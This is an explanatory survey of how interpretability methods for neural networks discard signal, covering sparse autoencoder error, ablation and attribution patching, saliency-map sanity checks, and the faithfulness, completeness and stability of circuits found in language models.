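# What interpretability methods leave out, and whether it still drives the model

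## Activations, explanations and discarded signal

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. This is hard for large language models because nobody wrote their rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, and the model's intermediate results are long, unlabeled lists of numbers. Many interpretability methods make these lists readable by discarding some of the information, which may still affect what the model does. Some methods set small or negative terms to zero. Others keep only the most influential parts of the network, or describe each list with a few dozen learned patterns and ignore the rest.

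### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one point for a given input. In a language model, a point is a layer and a token position, where a token is a word or part of one. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layers. Attention layers, each made of several attention heads that run in parallel, move information between token positions. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position separately.

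*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these layers connect. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final step turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split a logit, to a good approximation, into contributions from separate parts of the network. Information also stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a faint signal in an early layer can still have an effect many layers later.

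The individual numbers in an activation rarely have one meaning each. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that features packed this way interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbors look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because the network can then filter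 out most of the small false signals.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case of superposition, in which a network stores two features in a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores the first minus the second. The result is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active, because the stored number is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature is independently active on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand. Superposition therefore gives some reason to expect small, meaningless disturbances inside a network that works well.

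### Reconstruction and what it leaves over

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large set, it should be possible to learn the set and then list which features are active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as an identity:

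x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here x is the original activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each v is the direction of one feature, and the matching f is that feature's strength on this input, which is zero for nearly all features. The vector b is the same for every input. The last term, ε, is the reconstruction error, x − x̂.

The identity x = x̂ + ε holds for any dictionary, even a terrible one, because ε is defined as whatever the dictionary missed. An explanation that cites only the features in x̂ adds the assumption that ε did not matter.

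The size of ε depends on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. These SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token position. The feature ranked seventeenth is set to exactly zero, however close it was to the sixteenth. At two neighboring layers, the SAEs leave 12.5 and 14.8 percent of the variance unexplained. Marks and colleagues report errors of 1 to 15 percent of the variance for their own SAEs on the same model.

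Such a percentage is an average over many inputs, while ε is a vector that points in a different direction on each token, so two dictionaries with the same percentage can leave out quite different things. A small share of the variance can also have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's vector for a concept into two pieces. The first piece used only directions tied to the likelihood of particular output tokens, and it held about 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped this piece for the corresponding piece of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder had the same effect in 5 percent of trials.

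### Ablation, attribution and circuits

The standard way to find out what a component of a network does is ablation, which means replacing its activity with something else and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the activity with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation with its value on a different input. Marks and colleagues use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. If copying a component's value from the plural run into the singular run shifts that preference toward "are", the component carries information about grammatical number.

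The value used to replace a component's activation affects the result of an ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since it isn't necessarily a neutral state for a component. Zeroing a component that has no role in a task can still give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive, which damages the output. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so disruptive that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. Mean ablation is less disruptive because it preserves what the reference inputs have in common.

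Running a separate ablation for every part of a large model is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. An attribution score estimates how much one input, component or connection contributes to a chosen output. One common version, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a component's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that component. Two forward passes through the model and one backward pass give a score for every component. The method assumes that the output changes linearly with the component's value, which is sometimes wrong. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers, and switched to a slower method that combines the gradients at ten points between the component's original and changed values.

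A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular task. To test one, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else and compare the result with the full model. The comparison gives the circuit's faithfulness. In the version that Marks and colleagues use, it is

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is an average score on the task and "empty" means the model with every part ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone scores as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit. Completeness asks whether the circuit contains all the parts that do the task. Marks and colleagues check this by ablating the circuit and measuring what the rest of the model can still do.

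A circuit's measured faithfulness depends on how the rest of the model is ablated, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed by varying the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In the circuit's task, indirect object identification, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one name, and the model should end it with the other. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

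### Hiding signal and removing it

When people say that a method "drops" part of the signal, they can mean one of two things. The researcher may have hidden the signal, leaving it out of the diagram while the model still uses it. Or the researcher may have removed it from the computation and run the model without it, which, unlike hiding it, tests whether the signal mattered.

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. Pruning the graph hides part of the model's computation but does not change it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing, by its own measure, only 20 percent of the behavior explained. The model behind these graphs also adds the reconstruction errors back in, so that its output matches the original model's exactly. Because the added errors guarantee this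 match, it is not evidence that the features suffice. *Circuit Tracing* notes that an identical output does not guarantee an identical mechanism, and it tests the mechanism separately by perturbing features.

Marks and colleagues removed the reconstruction errors from their circuits and measured faithfulness again. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely reduced performance, and adding more features could not fully make up for the loss. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

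The same confusion can arise in experiments that edit a feature. If a researcher changes one feature's strength and leaves ε in place, an edit of size zero leaves the original activation unchanged. If the researcher first replaces x with x̂, the model may behave differently even before the edit, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns. Any change in the output then combines the effects of the edit and of losing ε.

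In an invented example, a model chooses "are" if its output is positive and "is" if it is negative. The output is the sum of 103 contributions. Three are large (+2.0, +1.5 and −1.0), and the other hundred are −0.03 each. A researcher's diagram includes only contributions of at least 0.5 in absolute size, so it shows the three large ones, which add up to +2.5. The hundred small ones add up to −3.0, so the true output is −0.5. The contributions in the diagram would produce "are", but the model chooses "is" because of the ones left out.

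Nothing in the diagram reveals this, and every item in it is correct. The three items make up 60 percent of the total absolute size of all the contributions, and each omitted one is about a seventeenth of the threshold. Hiding the hundred from the diagram leaves the model's output at −0.5. Setting them all to zero moves it to +2.5, which shows that their presence matters. Zeroing them one at a time would show almost no effect, since each moves the output by 0.03. Mean ablation could miss the effect altogether, because it tests whether a part's variation from input to input matters. If the small contributions are −0.03 on every input, their average is also −0.03, and replacing them with it leaves the output unchanged.

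Ablation can also mislead. The output may stay the same because another part of the network does the same job, so an unchanged output does not prove that the removed part was irrelevant. The output may also change only because the ablation pushed the model into a state that no real input would produce.

### Noise or missing computation

If the hundred small contributions kept the same size but each had a random sign, +0.03 or −0.03, they would mostly cancel. Their sum would typically lie about 0.3 from zero, so the output would stay close to +2.5 and the three-item diagram would describe it well. Much of the disagreement about discarded signal is over whether real models resemble this case or the previous one.

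On one reading, discarded signal is noise that has little effect on the model. Superposition should produce some of this noise, because overlapping features interfere with one another and the network filters out small interference. As a side effect, superposition also creates connections between features in the network's weights, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. If so, a method that drops the noise and these connections describes the model more cleanly and accurately.

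Discarded signal may instead contain computation that the method cannot express. Sparse dictionaries are poor at representing concepts that need many directions at once or are active on most inputs. Training rewards accuracy but penalizes the use of features, so even an ordinary feature can end up in the error ε if it improves accuracy by less than the penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which a real feature can remain in the error even when further training would not change the dictionary. An ε that is large or looks patternless to a human reader is therefore not proof of noise.

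Experiments can help show whether the discarded signal is noise or part of the model's computation. If it is noise, removing it should do about as much damage as a random disturbance of the same size, and putting it back should not restore any specific behavior. If it is part of the computation, removing it should change particular answers in a consistent direction, and moving it from one input to another should shift the model's answer to the second input partly toward its answer to the first.

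The result of comparing SAE errors with random changes depends on the direction of those changes. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts an early finding that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of equal size, which looked like evidence that SAEs miss some of the model's computation. The gap disappeared when later researchers used random changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Models are evidently more sensitive to changes in such directions, whether or not the changes are meaningful.

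Evidence that omitted components matter is stronger when adding them back restores a specific behavior. Zhang and colleagues looked at inputs where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. The 26-head circuit reproduced only 14.2 percent of those mistakes, although it agreed with nearly all of the model's correct answers. The researchers then searched for omitted attention heads that would restore the mistakes. With 63 additions, each a head at a particular token position, the circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the mistakes on new inputs, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of matched size did worse. For these mistakes, at least, the discarded heads were doing part of the computation, even though the circuit had a high faithfulness score without them.

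## Heatmaps cleaned by zeroing gradients

Zeroing part of a signal to get a readable explanation is older than today's large language models. In the mid-2010s, researchers developed several ways to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. The simplest, the saliency map, is a heatmap of the gradient of the network's score for one class, such as "tabby cat", with respect to every pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. These maps are usually speckled with noise, even over plain background. Two methods from 2014, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, produce much cleaner pictures by setting some of the gradients to zero as they pass back from the score to the pixels.

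### What each rule drops

The classifiers in question are convolutional networks. Their early layers slide small filters across the image, and their last few layers, called dense layers, combine the results into class scores. Most layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. To get the gradient at the pixels, the computer works backward through the layers, and the methods differ only in what they do at each ReLU unit. Let y be the unit's input during the forward pass. Let R be the gradient arriving from above, meaning the change in the class score for each unit of increase in the ReLU's output. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put the methods in a common form:

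- plain gradient: pass R on if y > 0, otherwise pass 0
- DeconvNet: pass R on if R > 0, otherwise pass 0
- guided backpropagation: pass R on if both y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0

Only the first rule follows from calculus. The table applies all three to one unit in four invented situations.

| y | R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
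| 2.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1.0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the unit is active and counts against the class, and both newer methods drop it. In the third row, the unit is off, so a small change in its input would not change its output, but DeconvNet passes the gradient on anyway.

Because the rule applies at every layer, it also discards some evidence for the class. Suppose a pixel feeds the unit in the second row with a weight of −2, so that brightening the pixel suppresses the unit. The true gradient along this path is −0.7 × −2 = +1.4, so a brighter pixel would raise the class score. But guided backpropagation has already replaced the −0.7 with zero, and the pixel gets no credit from this path.

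Grad-CAM, another widely used method, discards negative values only once, at the end. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids showing where in the image each learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and applies a ReLU to the sum. If two grids have weights 0.8 and −0.5, and their activations at some location are 1 and 3, the sum there is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, and Grad-CAM displays 0. It also displays 0 where both activations are 0, so a viewer cannot tell a region that counts against the class from one that has no bearing on it. Averaging the gradients also loses information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes a later variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging because averaging can make the map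 misrepresent the prediction.

### Rectified Gradient

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) tested an early suggestion that plain gradient maps are noisy because the scattered pixels do matter to the network. It replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with random pixels, which made the corner useless for the task. The trained network's saliency maps still highlighted that corner.

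Kim and colleagues think the cause is that networks do not filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. Any feature with a positive input gets through the ReLU, relevant or not, and the gradient later flows back through the same unit. To support this, they blanked out internal activations belonging to either the object or the background in 100 images. Removing the object's activations hurt the correct class much more, although the network seemed to keep both kinds about equally often. They judged how often each kind was kept by looking at feature maps, and left measuring it to future work.

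Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, multiplies each unit's activation a by the gradient R arriving from above, and treats the product as the unit's importance score. The rule is:

pass R on if a × R > τ, otherwise pass 0

The threshold τ at each layer is a chosen percentile of that layer's importance scores, so some gradient always gets through. In most of their comparisons, Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile, which lets gradient through about 2 percent of the units in a layer. At the input, the method multiplies each pixel's remaining gradient by the pixel's value and sets negative results to zero.

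With τ = 0, the rule gives the same map as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, once negative values are removed. Adding a tiny constant to every activation gives the corresponding version of DeconvNet, because units that are off can then pass gradient too. The researcher chooses the percentile that sets τ, and this choice heavily affects how much of the scene appears to matter. For a photograph of a butterfly, varying the percentile between 20 and 80 made almost no difference to the map, probably because most activations are zero, which keeps τ near zero. Between 80 and 90, the map showed the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, it showed mainly the spots on the wing.

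Kim and colleagues justify the rule with an example in which four units contribute +3, +20, −100 and 0 to an output. If only one unit may pass, Rectified Gradient keeps the +20 unit and drops the −100 unit, which has by far the largest effect. They considered ranking units by absolute size but rejected it, arguing that a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so the important units are those that raise that score. Their rule is a reasonable way to find what supports the chosen class, but it does not account for the score itself, which in this example is −77 before any constant term.

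Kim and colleagues also compared the methods numerically. In one test they replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with a constant, retrained a network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. Rectified Gradient scored 0.5385, where lower is better, against 0.5562 for a random ranking and 0.5408 for the best competitor, which multiplies the gradient by the input. In the reverse test they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels, and Rectified Gradient had a much larger lead, scoring 0.3382 against 0.4438 for random and 0.3928 for the runner-up. Guided backpropagation scored 0.5504 on the first test and 0.4270 on the second. The plain saliency map did no better than random on either.

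Rectified Gradient therefore seems better at finding pixels the task doesn't need than at finding those it does. The tests are also flawed, because retraining produces a different network from the one the heatmap is meant to explain, as Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. A pixel can be useful to the new network even if the old one didn't use it. Kim and colleagues also found that their method put less weight on the background than competing methods did. This is only partly reassuring, since classifiers do use backgrounds. Arras and colleagues mention networks that fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

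### Randomizing the weights

More basically, a map should depend on the network it explains. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the top layer and continuing downward until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. At each step they redrew the map and compared it with the original, using rank correlation between pixel values and two measures of visual similarity. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

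Plain gradient maps changed as the weights did, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when the network was entirely random. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also stayed almost the same. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps.

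The researchers judged that Grad-CAM passed the check, although by one visual similarity measure, its maps on Inception v3 changed about as little as those of guided backpropagation. Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, gave mixed results. A bird was still recognizable in their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. This change would not have been visible in the absolute values alone. The bird's outline comes partly from the photograph, because both methods multiply by the input image.

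Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorize shuffled training labels. On handwritten digits, the guided backpropagation heatmaps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned no real connection between the digit's shape and its label.

### Why the maps barely change

Nie and colleagues explain this result by working out what guided backpropagation does in a small convolutional network with random weights. For one patch p of the image, the map is proportional to a sum over all filters:

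Σ h(Vᵢ) wᵢ, counting only filters with wᵢ · p > 0

Here wᵢ is a filter and Vᵢ is the gradient reaching it from above. The function h sets negative gradients to zero in guided backpropagation and leaves them unchanged in the plain gradient. A filter responds to a patch only if it points in roughly the same direction as the patch, so the average of the responding filters points in the patch's direction. Guided backpropagation never gives these filters a negative multiplier, so they add up to a scaled copy of the patch. Together, the copies of all the patches approximately recover the photograph, whichever class the researcher asks about. With the plain gradient, the multipliers are negative as often as positive, so the sum is noise.

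DeconvNet does not account for whether a filter responded, so it also gives noise in this small network. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighborhood, largely restores the dependence on whether a filter responded, and the image reappears. Experiments on a cat photograph matched all of these predictions.

Training does change the maps, but mostly through the early layers. The first filters learn to detect edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, which helps explain the crisp outlines. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the lower part of VGG-16, another image classifier, and left the upper part random. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the dense layers were trained or random. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network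 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, but the other two maps hardly changed.

The problem seems to come from altering the backward pass at every layer. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) describes it as convergence, in which signals that differ at a high layer end up pointing the same way lower down, and reports that this can happen only when a method modifies the backward rule. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. Grad-CAM computes its weights from ordinary gradients and applies a single ReLU afterward, so it hides negative evidence, but its map still depends on the upper layers.

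### What the maps can still support

Defenders of these methods have questioned the randomization check. Arras and colleagues note that it does not directly assess an explanation of a real prediction. They add that an image classifier detects the same features whatever class it chooses and separates the classes only in the last layer, so similar maps for different classes are expected. The second point is a fair answer to the complaint that guided backpropagation ignores the class, but it does not explain why the map would look the same for an untrained network.

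*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a stronger defense by arguing that the outcome depends on the images. In its experiments, the pictures contained both a shape and a digit, and one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. This fits the theory of Nie and colleagues, because trained filters determine which patches reach the map, and a network trained only to read digits may have filters that ignore shapes. A guided backpropagation map can then show where the useful information was without showing how the network used it.

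*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) comes to a similar view. It treats the maps as showing the input information that went into a decision, rather than as scoring each pixel, and notes that they have helped people detect spurious correlations. Sarpong and Commey take a stricter view in their survey, arguing that a map largely insensitive to the network's weights cannot by itself support strong claims about how that network reasons. Their checklist asks researchers to report the result of at least one randomization test and to disclose whether they clipped or thresholded the values before displaying them.

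Thresholding causes another problem when researchers treat the remaining scores as a list of connections, as they also do with scores for a language model's internal components. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines this step for forecasting models. Counting every input that scores above a cutoff as connected to the forecast produces a dependency graph, which is a claim about which inputs the model uses directly.

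Suppose two models forecast day three from days one and two, and day two is always half of day one plus noise. Model A forecasts the value of day two, and model B forecasts day two minus day one, so only model B uses day one directly. Consider a method that scores day one by how far knowing its value alone shifts the expected forecast. For each unit increase in day one, the expected forecast rises by half a unit in model A and falls by half a unit in model B. The absolute scores are identical, so no cutoff on them can separate the two models.

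The argument against gradients is more debatable. If day two is always half of day one, a model can contain a term that multiplies the difference between day two and half of day one. The term is zero on all real data, but its gradient with respect to day one is not. The preprint counts this as a false connection, but a researcher who wants to know what the model would do if only day one changed could reasonably call it true.

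The preprint also argues that SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, fails on essentially the first example. In the preprint's own experiment, however, one version of SHAP correctly gave day one a score of 0.00 when the model did not use it directly. The results can also depend heavily on the cutoff. A score of 0.01 for day one counted as an error for one method, TS-MULE, when there was no direct connection, and as a success for another, Dynamask, when there was one. A cutoff of 0.02 would have reversed both verdicts.

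## Circuits selected by an importance threshold

Researchers apply similar cutoffs to the internal parts of language models. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) looked for circuits that keep 1 to 2 percent of these edges and still recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance on a task. The explanation omits everything that scores below the cutoff, and the score is usually an estimate.

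### From a task to a circuit

Circuit discovery starts with a task and a metric for how well the model performs it. In one task that Hanna and colleagues use, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet". The metric is the total probability the model gives to verbs that agree with "keys", minus the probability it gives to verbs that do not.

The next step is to score every node (an attention head, an MLP or a single neuron) or every edge. Activation patching does this by resample ablation, with the replacement value taken from the corrupted run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the resulting change in the metric, often called the indirect effect, as

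I(n) = L(clean prompt, with n set to its corrupted value) − L(clean prompt)

where n is the node and L is the metric. Each node needs its own run of the model. If every neuron at every token position counts as a node, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, 2.7 billion of them. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating the effect:

Î(n) = (corrupted value of n − clean value of n) × ∂L/∂n

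The gradient ∂L/∂n comes from the clean run. For an edge, the method multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

The researcher then keeps either every edge whose score exceeds a threshold or a fixed number of the top edges. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, so the circuit can also include edges that push against the right answer. They delete any edge that is not on a path from the input to the output. They then set every edge outside the circuit to its corrupted value and measure faithfulness with the formula given earlier. The "empty" score in that formula is then the full model's score on the corrupted prompts.

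Suppose the metric is 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A node has the value 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.8. Attribution patching estimates the node's effect as (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2. Actually patching the node lowers the metric to 3.0, so the true effect is −1.0. Both magnitudes exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the circuit includes the node either way. If the finished circuit scores 3.4, its faithfulness is (3.4 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.85.

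### Gradients that vanish or cancel

An error of 20 percent in a node's score rarely changes whether the node passes the threshold, but some errors are much larger. Suppose a node with activation a adds a to the metric when a is below 1 and adds 1 otherwise. Its activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching in the corrupted activation lowers the metric by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives the node a score of zero and the node is left out of the circuit.

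Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate importance, can underrate parts of attention heads because the function that sets a head's attention weights goes flat when the head attends almost entirely to one token. In Pythia-12B, an open model, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important nodes the method ranked far too low were keys and queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

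Hanna and colleagues use a more general remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They use five points. If the activation changes in proportion to the input, the node in the example has activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 at those points. The gradient is 1 at the first point and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is −0.6. This is well short of −1, but its magnitude exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

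A circuit's faithfulness can depend heavily on how edge importance is estimated. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching gave completely unfaithful circuits until Hanna and colleagues allowed it 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, so many of the chosen edges led nowhere that the cleanup step deleted the whole circuit. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to one essential edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP. On indirect object identification, measured by logit difference, attribution patching leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with or without integrated gradients, while circuits chosen by real activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

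Gradient estimates can also fail when a node has two large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a node raises the metric by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11 percent, the estimated total is about zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −1.8 leaves the direct effect of 2.0 in the estimate. They highlight three neurons that this step recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so it must have been missed for another reason.

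### Checking what the threshold dropped

Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP*, and it can still miss nodes. Researchers can easily catch false positives by actually patching the few hundred top nodes, but a false negative could be any of the millions of nodes they don't check. Kramár and colleagues designed a diagnostic for false negatives. They set aside the top nodes, 1,024 in their main example, and patch random subsets of the rest, many nodes at once. For each remaining node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference is an estimate of the node's own effect. They then use a statistical test to limit how large a missed effect could be, for example with 99 percent confidence that no remaining node has an effect larger than some value θ.

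In a test on a single pair of prompts, the limit came close to the size of the largest real miss fairly early. On a larger set of prompts with no big miss, the limit kept falling with more samples. The method assumes that the effects of nodes roughly add up. No attribution method had offered this kind of guarantee about the nodes it left out by default.

However, the limit applies to each dropped node separately, not to their sum. In the earlier invented example, a hundred contributions of −0.03 changed the model's choice of verb. A limit of 0.05 on every dropped node would be correct there, but the diagram would still predict the wrong verb. The subset runs contain information about the combined effect, because setting fifty of those contributions to zero moves the output by 1.5. A researcher could patch all the dropped nodes at once and report the result, as a faithfulness test does.

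A node can also matter a great deal on a few prompts but have a low average importance score over a dataset, even when every individual score is exact. Kramár and colleagues, for example, saw some nodes that responded only to one particular name.

### Backup parts and OR gates

Exact scores also miss parts that back each other up. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gates, in which several senders feed one receiver. It compares two ways to test a sender. Noising corrupts one sender in an otherwise clean run, as in the formula above. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one sender to its clean value.

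| Gate | The receiver works if | Effect of corrupting one sender | Effect of restoring one sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | every sender works | large | none |
| OR | at least one sender works | none | large |
| ADDER | each sender adds its share | partial | partial |

Most circuit discovery uses noising, so both senders of an OR gate score near zero. A gradient method then drops both. A greedy search keeps one, because it removes edges one by one and leaves them out. Once it has removed the first sender, the second becomes essential. The order of the search therefore determines which sender stays in the circuit.

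A circuit that keeps only one sender can still get a perfect faithfulness score, because one sender is enough to do the task. The circuit is incomplete, though, and disabling it in the full model would leave the behavior intact because the omitted sender would still work. AtP*'s diagnostic will sometimes corrupt both senders in the same subset, but it is designed to estimate each node's effect alone, and the true effect is zero for a sender with a working backup.

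Chen and colleagues propose running noising and denoising together. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three discovery methods, three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. For the same number of edges, the combined circuits had about the same faithfulness scores as the usual ones, but removing the combined circuits did more damage to the model. The difference in damage was largest for the gradient method, as the theory predicts.

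They also removed one or two edges at a time from each kind of gate. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed, because they had labeled an edge "OR" if denoising found it and noising did not. A more informative finding was that, in the indirect object identification circuit, the senders of an OR gate nearly all had the same function according to earlier research, while those of an AND gate usually had different ones.

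It is debatable whether a circuit should include backups that never act in normal use. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván describe a model in which node B₁ does part of a task and suppresses B₂, which would otherwise do the same thing. The usual formal definition of completeness asks that the circuit and the full model keep matching when both lose any subset K of the circuit's nodes:

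|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

F measures performance, C is the circuit and M is the full model. A circuit without B₂ fails this test, because removing B₁ breaks the circuit but not the model. Niels and Iván think it is debatable whether that counts as a fault. B₂ is irrelevant to describing what the model does on ordinary inputs, but leaving it out is a serious mistake for someone who wants to switch the behavior off.

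Their second example shows how the ablation method can affect whether a circuit passes the completeness test. Node A does a task perfectly by itself, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. If the researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit containing only A still works, but adding the +1 node ruins it, so the smaller circuit passes the test and the larger one fails. Under resample ablation, the −1 node would keep its constant value and both circuits would work.

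### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Repeated searches disagree, as expected if OR gates let a search pick either of two senders. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the disagreement to the individual scores. They used exact patching to calculate the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt of the indirect object identification task. Across prompts, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Exact patching involves no approximation, so this variation is real. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

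They then reran the whole search on datasets made by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from each original dataset, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72 percent of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average of 0.799, but this figure excludes subject-verb agreement, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

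Settings that papers often treat as technical details also affect which circuit is found. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, on a task where the model must give a later end year for a war that began in, for example, 1741, one method found a 28-edge circuit with mean ablation and a 16-edge circuit with patching from corrupted prompts. Their Jaccard index was 0.571, which means that the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, so changing the ablation mostly moved the cutoff in this case. When scores were also combined across prompts by their median instead of their sum, the result was a nearly separate circuit of 10 edges, only 3 of which were in the 28-edge circuit. All three circuits did about equally well, each disagreeing with the full model's answer on about 20 percent of prompts.

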